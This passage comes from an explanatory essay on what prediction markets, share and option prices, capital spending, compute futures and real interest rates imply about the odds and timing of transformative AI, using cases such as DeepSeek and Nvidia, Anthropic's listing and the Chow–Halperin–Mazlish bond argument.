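- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million;
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Remmelt had wanted to measure investment, because he thought funding would probably collapse while customers kept paying. Abramovitch objected to measures that interest rates or tariffs could affect. They also discussed Anthropic's valuation, but Remmelt worried that its executives would avoid selling shares at a lower price. The compromise was easy to check, but it depended on the revenues that Remmelt expected to hold up best.

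The odds implied a 16.7% chance of a crash. Abramovitch's estimate was about 4%, while Remmelt started at roughly 25% and cut his to about 12.5% within two weeks. At that lower estimate, Remmelt expected to lose money, but he planned to give any winnings to people organising against weakened AI companies. The bet was still fair to him if a dollar would do 1.4 times as much good after a crash as without one. By early 2026, the AI companies had earned too much for him to win, and Abramovitch had asked for payment, according to comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*.

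### Scoring forecasts after advanced AI exists

Forecasters could also write down their answers now and have them scored only once advanced AI exists. A very capable AI might easily answer questions that people can't settle today, such as whether a particular law made a disaster less likely. Until then, a fund would invest the prize money.

Every prize is paid after advanced AI arrives, so a general fall in the value of money shrinks all the prizes without favouring any answer. But it makes forecasters less willing to work. If there is a 20% chance that AI arrives in time and the fund can still pay, a $10,000 prize has an expected value of at most $2,000. If money will be worth half as much to the winner, that maximum falls to $1,000, before allowing for the wait.

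The scheme would mostly attract people who already expect advanced AI soon. It couldn't measure the chance that AI arrives, because nobody gets a score if it doesn't. Forecasters would also get no feedback for years, and they would have to predict the judgement of an AI whose values and controllers they don't know.

### Which designs have people used?

| Design | What it fixes | What remains | Real money? |
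|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | The pessimist can use the money before the end | Default; the sceptic's repayment may matter little after a boom | Yes, in private bets by Caplan and Grilo |
| Payout in assets | A broad fund can bring k × g close to 1 | Extinction; the price depends on the asset | Yes, Hanson and Fox's private bet; Hanson's insurance is untried |
| Chained contracts | Traders get their money back each year | The last contract's distortion passes back | No known AI example |
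| Earlier milestones | Money is still worth about the same | The link to later events is a guess | Yes, on exchanges and in private bets |
| Scoring after advanced AI | AI may settle questions people can't | Prizes are distant and may never come | No known example |

Bettors could combine payment in advance with a payout in shares. The sceptic would pay the pessimist $100 now and later receive whatever $200 invested in a world share fund today is worth by then. If AI made the fund grow eightfold, the sceptic would get $1,600 instead of an inflation-adjusted $200. A pessimist who had spent the $100 and owned no shares might be unable to pay, so the sceptic would do best to bet with someone who already owns shares in the fund.

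## What do the prices of AI shares and computing power say about AI progress?

Investors stake far more money on AI companies' shares than traders stake on AI milestones. On 3 December 2026, a quiet day, traders paid about $750 million for options on Nvidia's shares, according to Portfolio's *Piaci furcsaságokra figyeltek fel a szakértők az Nvidia-vezér meghallgatása közben* (2026). Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 had drawn $78,000 in total by June. Because more money is at stake, share prices probably reflect investors' knowledge better than thinly traded event contracts do. But no written rule ties a share's payout to a milestone, so a reader who wants a forecast has to work out how share prices relate to the milestone.

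A share is a claim on a company's future profits. In the simplest model, the company pays its shareholders D dollars next year, the payment grows at a rate g forever, and investors require a yearly return of r, the discount rate. The price is then

D / (r − g)

If the dividend D is $1, the required return r is 8% and the growth rate g is 5%, the share is worth $33. If AI raises growth to 6%, it is worth $50. But if the same news makes the future look riskier, or pushes up the return on bonds, investors may require 9%. The share would then still be worth $33, even though investors had learnt something important about AI.

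Timing also affects share prices, as it does the prices of event contracts. At a discount rate of 10%, a profit that arrives in ten years instead of five is worth 38% less today, so a delay can lower a share price as much as a cut in profits.

The same news can also push two companies' shares in opposite directions. An AI agent that does office work is good for its maker and bad for a software company that charges per office worker. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* links a sell-off in early 2026 partly to a widely read scenario in which AI destroys the business models of many established companies. Gong's *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) reports exploratory studies in which announcements about AI agents' abilities affected companies' share prices unevenly.

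### DeepSeek and Nvidia

Nvidia's share price is an imperfect proxy for AI progress. The company sells most of the chips that AI companies use, but its shares fell in January 2025 because AI had improved.

On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek had earlier estimated that the computing for the final training run of R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, a small fraction of what investors thought such a model required. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, from about $143 to $118. The company lost nearly $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Apple's shares rose about 3% and Meta's about 2% the same day.

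Nvidia's shares crashed a week after R1 was released. Investors seem to have reasoned that if good models need fewer chips, Nvidia will sell fewer of them, while companies that use AI will pay less for it. Someone who treated Nvidia's share price as a gauge of AI progress would have concluded that the outlook for AI had suddenly worsened. The delay also shows that share prices on a model's release day may not reflect its effect.

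The fall in Nvidia's shares was probably an overreaction, even as a forecast of chip sales. The shares rose about 9% the next day, and the five largest American buyers of AI equipment increased their capital spending by 69% that year. Cheaper AI can increase demand for chips if people use much more of it.

Nvidia's share price can also move a long way without any news about AI's abilities. It fell from $204.64 on 30 October 2026 to $150.49 on 27 November, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Headed for Its Worst Month Since April 2022* (2026). During that month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. On 23 November, with Huang back, the shares rose more than 30%, a bigger move than DeepSeek's model had caused. MarketWatch's *Short sellers get smoked as Nvidia tallies biggest one-day gain* (2026) called the rise the biggest one-day gain in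 stock-market history.

### Probabilities from options

Option prices give more detail than a share price because traders can use options to bet on a particular range of share prices. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, up to a set date.

Suppose Nvidia trades at about $150, and a trader buys a call with a strike of $200 and sells one with a strike of $210, both expiring in a year, at a net cost of $1.50. If the share ends below $200, both options are worthless. If it ends above $210, the first is worth $10 more than the second, so the trader collects $10. In between, the payout rises dollar for dollar with the share. This combination, known as a call spread, is close to an event contract that pays $10 if Nvidia finishes above the range, and its market-implied probability is

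$1.50 / $10 = 15%

The 15% figure lies between the chance of finishing above $210 and the chance of finishing above $200, ignoring interest and any difference in what a dollar is worth depending on the outcome. With options at enough strike prices, a reader can build a distribution of future prices.

The $1.50 is invented, but Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Reports in About an Hour*, calculated from real option prices that traders expected a move of 8.5% in either direction when Nvidia reported its results on 17 November. The usual method is to add the price of a call to the price of a put (the right to sell), both with strikes at the current share price, and divide the total by the share price. The pair pays out the size of the move whichever way it goes, so its cost is roughly the average move that traders expect. If the possible moves follow a bell curve, an average of 8.5% means a standard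 deviation of about 10.7% and about a 21% chance of a rise of more than 8.5%.

That 21% may be too high. According to Phillips, 8.5% was twice the average move after Nvidia's previous eight reports. If the old average still held, the chance of such a rise would be about 6%. Traders had good reasons to expect a larger move than usual, since this was the first report without Huang and followed a steep sell-off. But some buyers use options as insurance and will pay more than the expected payout, so the difference was not necessarily all a forecast, and it is hard to tell how much of it was. Before the August report, options had implied a move of 5.4%, or about $280 billion of market value, according to The News International's *Nvidia shares face $280B swing after earnings, Options show* (2026).

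Neither percentage is the probability of an AI milestone. To get one from the other, a reader has to know how likely the share price is to finish above the range with the milestone and without it. Let m be the probability of the milestone. The 15% from the call spread must then equal

m × (chance with the milestone) + (1 − m) × (chance without it)

If the chance of finishing above the range is 30% with the milestone and 10% without it, m is 25%. If the two chances are 16% and 14%, m is 50%. If the milestone is a cheap model that hurts Nvidia, so that the chances are 5% and 20%, m is 33%. Three readers with these different assumptions can accept the same option price and still disagree about how likely the milestone is and how it would affect Nvidia. They can't use the options market to determine which of them is right.

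### What companies' spending implies

Another approach is to look at companies' spending instead of their share prices. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. They expect it to reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027, and ask how productive AI would have to be for this spending to break even.

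In their model, a company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar spent only just earns its required return. If AI becomes twice as productive, the company wants twice as much equipment, so the growth in its equipment reveals how much more productive its managers think AI has become. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced what wore out. The companies therefore started with $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion of it. They spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, which covers the new equipment and the replacement of what wears out. The implied rise in productivity is

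(2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7 times

AI made up only about 3% of the economy's output before the boom, so multiplying AI's output by 2.7 adds about 5% to the total. To get larger effects, Wachter and Wachter add two more booms of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% probability.

| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed probability | Added GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
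|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

Wachter and Wachter base only the first boom on the spending data. They chose a 50% probability for each later boom because it represents the greatest uncertainty, so companies' investment does not imply a 25% chance of a singularity.

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the probability of a boom in the years after 2030. They put investors' required return at about 8% a year after inflation, made up of a 2.7% bond yield and an assumed 5% for the risk of holding shares. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 were 1.06% of the price. Subtracting this from the required return leaves expected growth of roughly 7% a year, which a boom probability of 4% a year would produce. If investors now accept 3% for the risk instead of 5%, the same share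 prices imply growth of under 5% and a boom probability below 3%. The calculation also treats the growth of all 500 companies' dividends as if it came from an AI sector.

#### Do the managers know?

The figure of 2.7 measures what managers appear to believe, and Wachter and Wachter note that the managers could be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. The same calculation applied to those companies would have implied a productivity boom that did not happen.

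Competition may also lead each company to spend more than the industry can collectively justify. If five companies each build enough to serve 40% of the market, together they will build twice what the market needs, even if they all forecast its size correctly. Half the spending would imply that productivity rises about 1.6 times instead of 2.7.

Wachter and Wachter partly answer this by repeating the calculation for each company, assuming that company expects to be the only survivor. The implied boom then ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. So each company's spending makes sense only if it expects a great deal of growth, but at most one of the five can be the only survivor, and the calculation doesn't show that there will be enough customers for all of them.

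The spending plans aren't independent evidence either. The 2027 figure, which makes up 44% of the four-year total, is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, because none of the companies had given formal guidance for that year. If 2027 spending only matched the 2026 forecast, the implied boom would fall from 2.7 times to 2.4 times. Amazon's part of the 2027 figure rests partly on promises by OpenAI and Anthropic to use its chips. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing, of which about $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. So some of Amazon's apparent confidence in AI is Anthropic's, and if Anthropic can't pay, both will have been wrong for the same reason.

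On the other hand, cautious managers may invest less than they think AI justifies, and a company with market power may hold back to keep prices high. Still, overspending seems the larger risk at the moment. By November 2026, shareholders, at least, had become less sure than managers that AI spending would pay off. The Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October amid such doubts, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

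### Anthropic and OpenAI

Until November 2026, investors who wanted to bet on AI models through the stock market had to buy shares in companies that also sold chips, advertising or cloud services. Anthropic's listing on 19 November let them buy shares in a company whose main product is an AI model. Anthropic sold the shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 and closed the day at $97.17.

Estimates of Anthropic's value on its Nasdaq debut differ because they use different share prices and share counts. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) used the opening price. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) used the closing price and gives about $1.3 trillion for existing shares, or $1.8 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares the company may have to issue later. Polymarket's traders had favoured a value of $1.50 trillion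 to $1.75 trillion, between the two closing figures, so whether they were right depends on how the contract counts shares.

The valuation had also changed a great deal before anyone could trade the shares. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October. They cut this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and then to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November. The first cut may have reflected real news about profits. The second followed a fall in the whole market, so it probably doesn't reflect an expectation that Anthropic's models would improve more slowly.

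Anews estimates that the offer price of $83 a share values Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion, roughly 20 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Suppose Anthropic pays no dividends, issues no new shares, and is valued at 20 times its yearly profit in ten years. By a rough calculation, a buyer who wants a 10% yearly return needs Anthropic to earn about $180 billion a year by 2036, while a buyer who wants 15% needs about $280 billion. The same share price is therefore consistent with very different profit forecasts, depending on the return buyers want.

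Both profits would be enormous, but neither requires AGI. Anthropic might earn that much by selling very good programming tools to most of the world's companies. It might also build a far more capable model and earn less, because rivals match it or because Anthropic holds it back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised at the listing to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. If the company keeps that promise, an alarming leap in its models' abilities could delay its revenue and lower its share price.

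OpenAI has no public share price. In its latest funding round, it was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before counting the new money, according to The Paypers. A company negotiates such a figure with a few investors, and people who think it is too high have no easy way to bet against it. Investors in private rounds often get protections that ordinary shares lack, such as a first claim on the proceeds if someone buys the company cheaply, so multiplying the price of their shares by the total number of shares overstates what the company is worth.

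Event contracts fill some of this gap. Polymarket's contracts on Anthropic's value at listing worked much like call spreads on a share that did not yet trade, and Kalshi's contract on an OpenAI listing covers the timing. A continuous price for an unlisted company is harder to arrange. On 3 November the CFTC, the federal derivatives regulator, allowed American exchanges to offer perpetual futures on individual stocks, according to The Block's *CFTC approves individual stock perpetual futures trading in US* (2026). These contracts never expire, and exchanges usually keep them close to the share price by having one side make regular payments to the other when the two prices differ. An unlisted company has no share price, so its contract would have to follow the valuation from the last funding round or somebody's estimate, and traders would be forecasting that figure.

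### Contracts on the price of computing

The price of computing power seems to measure AI activity more directly than share prices do, since it doesn't depend on any one company's managers or debts. CME Group (2026), the largest American futures exchange, announced in August that it would offer futures on the rent of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. Each contract would cover a month's rent of one chip, about $2,200 at $3 an hour, and would follow an index published by the data company Silicon Data. AI companies could buy the futures to protect themselves against rising rents, and data-centre owners could sell them to protect themselves against a glut.

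*Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that CME had planned to start trading computing-power futures on 5 October but did not get approval in time. In November the CFTC extended its review by at least 60 days, so trading could not begin before early 2027 (聯合新聞網, *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*). The CFTC had raised the risk of manipulation, because the rental market is opaque and a few suppliers dominate it. Its consultation received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

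Intercontinental Exchange and Kalshi have announced similar plans and are waiting too. *The GPU compute index race begins* (Wong and Graham, 2026) describes exchanges forming partnerships with rival index publishers. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the long review, saying that Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). He may have meant Kalshi's event contracts on rents, which differ from the futures it plans.

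In late 2026, people could look up an index of current rents and rent chips through online marketplaces, but no public futures market priced rents a year or more ahead. The index may not reflect what all renters pay, because it covers chips rented on demand, and CME Group quotes Silicon Data's chief executive as saying that prices vary dramatically between providers, regions and types of contract. Semafor suggests that companies such as Meta could one day use Polymarket to protect themselves against changes in computing prices. But it also reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities won't take the other side of a trade if it expects to face insiders, and a large cloud company would know its own prices and building plans before anyone else.

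If the futures do start trading, their prices will be ambiguous for the same reason that Nvidia's share price was in January 2025. The same technical advance can raise or lower the demand for computing. Suppose a better method halves both the computing needed for each task and the task's price. If customers then buy one and a half times as many tasks, the demand for computing falls by 25%, and rents fall. If they buy three times as many, demand rises by 50%, and rents rise.

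Rents also depend on how many data centres companies build. The H100's rent should fall as better chips arrive, so a falling futures price for the H100 alone would be weak evidence about AI. If the rent of the newer B200 were expected to fall equally fast, that would suggest a glut or weak demand, though we still couldn't tell which.

### Shares as insurance

High AI share prices may partly reflect fear of AI. A worker who expects AI to take their job could buy AI shares, which would pay most if that happened and the worker needed money. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models investors who think this way.

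In the model, an AI "singularity" has a small chance of happening each year. It raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves ordinary investors' share, so their consumption falls by 25%. Dividends on AI shares roughly triple, while those on other shares rise by a fifth. Because the investors are poorer, each extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to them (the relative dollar value k from the earlier section). They therefore pay extra for AI shares before any singularity happens. The table shows the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend.

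| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares, if 20% of singularities cause extinction | Other shares, same case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

In the model, a 1% yearly chance of the event makes AI shares twice as expensive as others, relative to their dividends. Someone who ignored the insurance motive would infer from these prices a yearly chance of about 3%. They might also think investors were looking forward to the event, when the typical investor in the model dreads it. The possibility of extinction narrows the gap, because investors who die can't benefit from the insurance.

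AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and most of an appendix on how the agents worked, and he warns that its result on whether households would block AI is incorrect as written. The valuations are more reliable. Solving the model's pricing equation step by step does give 26.5 for AI shares at a 1% chance, although the paper's simplified formula would give about 76.

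The paper's main evidence that real investors behave like this is that the Nasdaq index, which is full of technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. Rising profits could explain much of that, as the paper concedes. In the model, AI shares are expensive because the public can't buy the stakes held by founders and early investors, so a large new listing should make existing AI shares cheaper. Anthropic's listing might have tested this prediction. Many of those shares did fall in the weeks before it, but Huang's resignation and worries about debt are simpler explanations.

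Shares can insure their owners only if the owners keep the gains, which is far from certain. Competition could pass most of the benefit to customers. OpenAI has already cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors it might cut them further, according to The Paypers. A government facing mass unemployment could tax AI profits heavily. In Chen's model, taxing the owners of AI to fund transfers to everyone else lowers the price of AI shares, partly because households protected by the transfers have less need to buy the shares as insurance.

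Share prices understate the chance of advanced AI when investors doubt that they will keep the gains. Suppose a company will be worth $1 trillion without transformative AI and $10 trillion with it, and investors give transformative AI a 10% chance. Ignoring the wait and any change in the value of a dollar, they should pay $1.9 trillion for the company. If they expect taxes and new rules to leave them only a third of the $10 trillion, they will pay about $1.23 trillion. An outsider who assumed that shareholders would keep everything would infer from that price that investors gave transformative AI a chance of less than 3%.

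## Would expected transformative AI show up in interest rates?

Share prices are hard to read as AI forecasts because they depend on which companies profit from AI and on whether shareholders keep the gains. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, economics researchers writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that long-term interest rates are a better guide. Government bond yields depend on how much people want to save, even though the bonds aren't claims on any AI company. Someone who expects AI to make them rich or kill them has little reason to save.

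They use the real interest rate, which is the rate after expected inflation. Anyone can read it from the yields of inflation-linked bonds such as TIPS, US Treasury bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The argument runs as follows:

1. Transformative AI would either make the economy grow extremely fast or put human survival at risk.
2. People who expect to be much richer, or dead, in 20 years save less and borrow more today.
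3. When fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, real interest rates rise.
4. Long-term real interest rates were low.
5. So either investors didn't expect transformative AI in the next 30 to 50 years, or the bond market was badly wrong.

Step 4 was easy to check against bond yields. At the end of 2022 the 10-year and 30-year US real yields were both 1.6%, and both had been below zero that March. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so its buyers accepted a steady loss of purchasing power.

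The argument is attractive because, in theory, good and bad outcomes push interest rates in the same direction, so their effects add up. Their effects on share prices can cancel out, because a boom may raise prices while extinction would make shares worthless.

### The formula

Economists express steps 2 and 3 as an equation for the real interest rate r over a given number of years:

r = ρ + γg + h − ½γ²v

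- ρ is time preference, the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later.
- γ, as before, measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer, and so also their aversion to risk.
- g is the average yearly growth of consumption.
- h is the extinction hazard, the yearly chance that everyone dies.
- v is the variance of growth. The last term is the precautionary term: people who are unsure how well off they will be save more in case things go badly, which lowers the rate.

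*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version of the essay, gives the same equation but includes the extinction hazard in time preference. The equation holds when the possible growth rates follow a bell curve.

With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk, the real rate is 3%. If everyone knew that growth would be 30% a year, a common benchmark for "explosive" growth, the rate would be 31%. An extinction hazard of 1% a year adds one percentage point.

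The precautionary term is tiny in normal times but can become large when growth is uncertain. If growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points a year, the term lowers the interest rate by 0.5 percentage points when γ is 1 and by 4.5 points when γ is 3. News about AI that raises expected growth can therefore lower the interest rate if it also makes growth uncertain enough.

### How far can a yield rise?

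The 31% figure assumes that everyone is sure. Investors who only think fast growth is possible will move the yield much less.

At a real yield of 3%, a bond that makes a single payment of $1 in 30 years costs about 41 cents today. If everyone became certain that growth would jump from 2% to 30% after year ten, the yield would be the average of ten years at 3% and twenty years at 31%, or about 22%. The bond's price would fall to less than a fifth of a cent.

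If people instead give the jump a 20% chance, the price is

0.8 × 40.7 + 0.2 × 0.15 ≈ 32.6 cents

which is a yield of only about 3.7%. The bond keeps its usual value in the 80% of futures without a boom. In the other 20% its payment is almost worthless, but it can't be worth less than nothing. So if p is the chance of transformative AI before the bond pays, the price can't fall below 1 − p of its normal level, and with T years to go the yield can rise by at most

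−ln(1 − p) / T

Extinction has the same limit, because a payment to nobody is also worth zero.

| Chance of transformative AI before the bond pays | Largest rise in a 10-year yield | Largest rise in a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16.1 points | 5.4 points |
| 95% | 30.0 points | 10.0 points |

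### What the low yields ruled out

Chow and colleagues calculated what the 30-year real rate would have been if investors had believed published AI forecasts. Their main case follows Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a forecast based on the computing power of the human brain. It assumes a 2% chance of transformative AI each year until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. It also assumes a 15% chance that transformative AI, if it arrives, kills everyone, and that it otherwise raises economic growth to 30%. The resulting 30-year real rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expects transformative AI.

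Those yearly chances amount to about 63% over the 30 years. A 63% chance can raise the rate by at most 3.3 points, so the predicted rise of 3.1 points is close to the limit. This is also why the assumption about extinction hardly matters. Raising extinction's share of cases from 0% to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because a dollar is worth almost as little after a couple of decades of explosive growth as it is after extinction.

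Chow and colleagues say the bond market was "decisively rejecting" the shortest timelines. In their example, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 should have raised the 30-year rate by 13 percentage points. But the example assumes the same yearly chance after 2027, which makes arrival by 2052 about 98% likely. If everyone instead thought that AI companies had an even chance of succeeding by 2027 and would otherwise be stuck for decades, the 30-year yield would rise by at most 2.3 points. It rose by 2 points during 2022 alone, from −0.4% to 1.6%, which Chow and colleagues attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

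A shorter bond is a better test of short timelines. If everyone saw a 50% chance that growth would jump to 30% after year five, and expected to share in it, the 10-year yield would rise by about 4.7 points. No such rise had occurred by early 2023. Yields at that time are therefore good evidence that bond investors didn't give an imminent, widely shared boom a 50% chance, but they are weak evidence against a 10% or 20% chance of one within 30 years.

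The model's starting point is too uncertain to distinguish a 5% chance of transformative AI from a 25% one. Without AI, it predicts a real rate of 2.8%, but the actual rate was 1.6%. That 1.2-point error is as large as the greatest possible effect of a 30% chance. Chow and colleagues reply that simple models of this kind are known to predict rates that are too high, and that the difference between the cases with and without AI is more informative than the level. That is a fair defence of their three-point main case, but it doesn't make the model precise enough to separate lower probabilities.

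### Growth and real rates in the data

The theory also depends on real interest rates tracking expected growth in practice. Chow and colleagues first compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with each country's growth over the following 10 to 20 years. When yields were one percentage point higher, later growth was roughly one point faster. On their fitted line, the American yield of 1.6% corresponds to forecast growth of 2.6% a year, and a British yield of −0.2% corresponds to 0.7%.

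The points on their charts provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would, because the ten-year growth periods overlap. The periods starting in 2005 and 2006, for example, share nine years. The four countries provide only about ten non-overlapping decades in total, and their economies tend to boom and slump together. Yields and growth may also have fallen over the years studied for different reasons. Chow and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

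The academic version adds surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. When forecasters expected an extra percentage point of annual growth over the next decade, real rates were typically about half a point higher, although estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. To keep out unreliable data, Chow and colleagues dropped cases where expected growth moved by more than half a point between consecutive surveys. This was sensible, but it meant they estimated the link from small changes and then applied it to a jump of 28 points.

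Earlier researchers mostly found a weaker or negative link, as Andrews and Farboodi note. Many used short-term rates, which can themselves slow growth when a central bank raises them to fight inflation. Others estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which is a bad guide when inflation is changing quickly. The newer results, which rely on long-term yields and forecasters' stated expectations, are more relevant to AI.

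There is much less evidence on how fear of extinction affects interest rates, because nobody has a record of how that risk has changed. Chow and colleagues instead rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies suggest that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that interest rates would respond.

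The Cold War would be a closer comparison, but the two versions contradict each other about it. According to the essay, people who feared nuclear war saved less. According to the academic version, Americans who feared it saved more and US saving rose when fear did, though a comparison of 19 countries suggested the opposite. Even a clear result might not apply to extinction, since survivors of a nuclear war would badly need their savings.

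### Yields since 2023

In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real yield at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He still didn't think investors expected transformative AI soon. He called the interest-rate argument a gut check. Expected growth of 30%, or even 10%, would push yields far beyond their historical range, he said, but he thought an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

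Halperin thought the rise in interest rates since the pandemic probably came from monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He also thought borrowing by AI companies was probably raising rates already, citing a Meta bond of about $27 billion. Such borrowing is weak evidence of transformative AI, because a company only needs to expect a good return on its data centres to borrow for them, and its borrowing can raise rates even if savers expect nothing unusual.

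Long-term yields also include extra returns for risk and for bonds that are hard to sell. Economists try to remove these to estimate the natural rate of interest, or r*, the short-term real rate that would prevail after temporary shocks had passed. "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that many estimates have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. It calls the rise a puzzle because news about budget deficits, AI and monetary policy explains little of it.

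Federal Reserve officials disagree about the direction of AI's effect on interest rates. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, argues that AI will increase investment and lead households to save less because they expect higher wages, and he has slightly raised his estimate of r*. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, argue that AI will lower costs and inflation, so the Fed can keep rates lower for some time without overheating the economy. A central bank can't hold real rates down forever, but it can do so long enough to make the 10-year yield a misleading guide to what investors expect from AI.

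A small difference in the assumed normal yield makes a large difference to the implied chance of transformative AI. Suppose the 30-year yield is 2.75% and AI accounts for everything above normal. The chance of transformative AI within 30 years must then be at least 7% if the normal yield is 2.5%, at least 20% if it is 2%, and at least 31% if it is 1.5%. So many things influence yields that economists would struggle to rule out any of these normal rates.

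### A race for wealth

In Chow and colleagues' model, everyone shares equally in the boom. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) instead assumes that AI replaces all human workers and that their former wages go to whoever controls the AI. Households that are richer when AI arrives get more AI labour, and in the main case a household with 10% more wealth gets 10% more.

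This gives every household a reason to save as much as it can before AI arrives. Because they all do so, each gives up consumption without gaining an advantage over the others.

More saving normally lowers interest rates, but not in Maresca's model, where households get a share of AI labour only by owning capital, such as machines and buildings. Lending money earns them no share, so they demand much more interest to lend. The table shows real interest rates in the first year, with the chance of transformative AI taken from either Cotra or Metaculus forecasters.

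| Forecast and length of loan | No race for wealth | Race for wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, one year | 3.05% | 9.85% |
| Cotra, 30 years | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus, one year | 3.07% | 16.34% |
| Metaculus, 30 years | 5.66% | 12.47% |

If real investors behaved like this, low yields would be even stronger evidence that they didn't expect transformative AI. One-year rates, which hardly move without the race, would also be informative.

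But households in the model start by saving about 80% of what the economy produces, which Maresca calls extreme. The result also depends on treating bonds differently from other wealth. A family with $1 million in Treasury bonds could presumably sell them and buy AI shares, or use its money to influence politicians, as easily as a family with $1 million in property. If bonds secured the same share of AI labour as capital, they would only have to pay the same return as capital, which falls in the model as households save more. The race for wealth could then lower interest rates instead of raising them.

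### Unequal gains

Maresca reached almost the opposite result in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. In the paper, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall somewhat at every maturity, even if firms adopt AI quickly.

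The difference comes from workers who live on their wages and can't invest in risky assets. They expect AI to take their income, so they save heavily in safe assets, and this demand lowers the interest rate. Maresca doesn't think this refutes his earlier paper. He says the two "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", as quoted in The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher*.

As with event contracts, a few bad futures can outweigh many good ones. Suppose a saver gives transformative AI a 20% chance within 30 years, made up of a 15% chance that it makes them very rich and a 5% chance that it leaves them with a fifth of what they would otherwise consume. With γ at 1, a dollar is worth almost nothing to them in the first case and five times its usual value in the second. Relative to its normal price, the bond is worth

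0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.05

so its price goes up, and a 3% yield falls to about 2.8%. The yield has an upper limit for a given chance of transformative AI but no similar lower limit, because a dollar can't be worth less than nothing but can be worth any multiple of its usual value to someone poor enough.

Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection about inequality. They argued that bond prices reflect the views of people with a lot of money, so if a small elite expects to become very rich, its reluctance to save should have the most influence on those prices. They also doubted that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting almost everyone.

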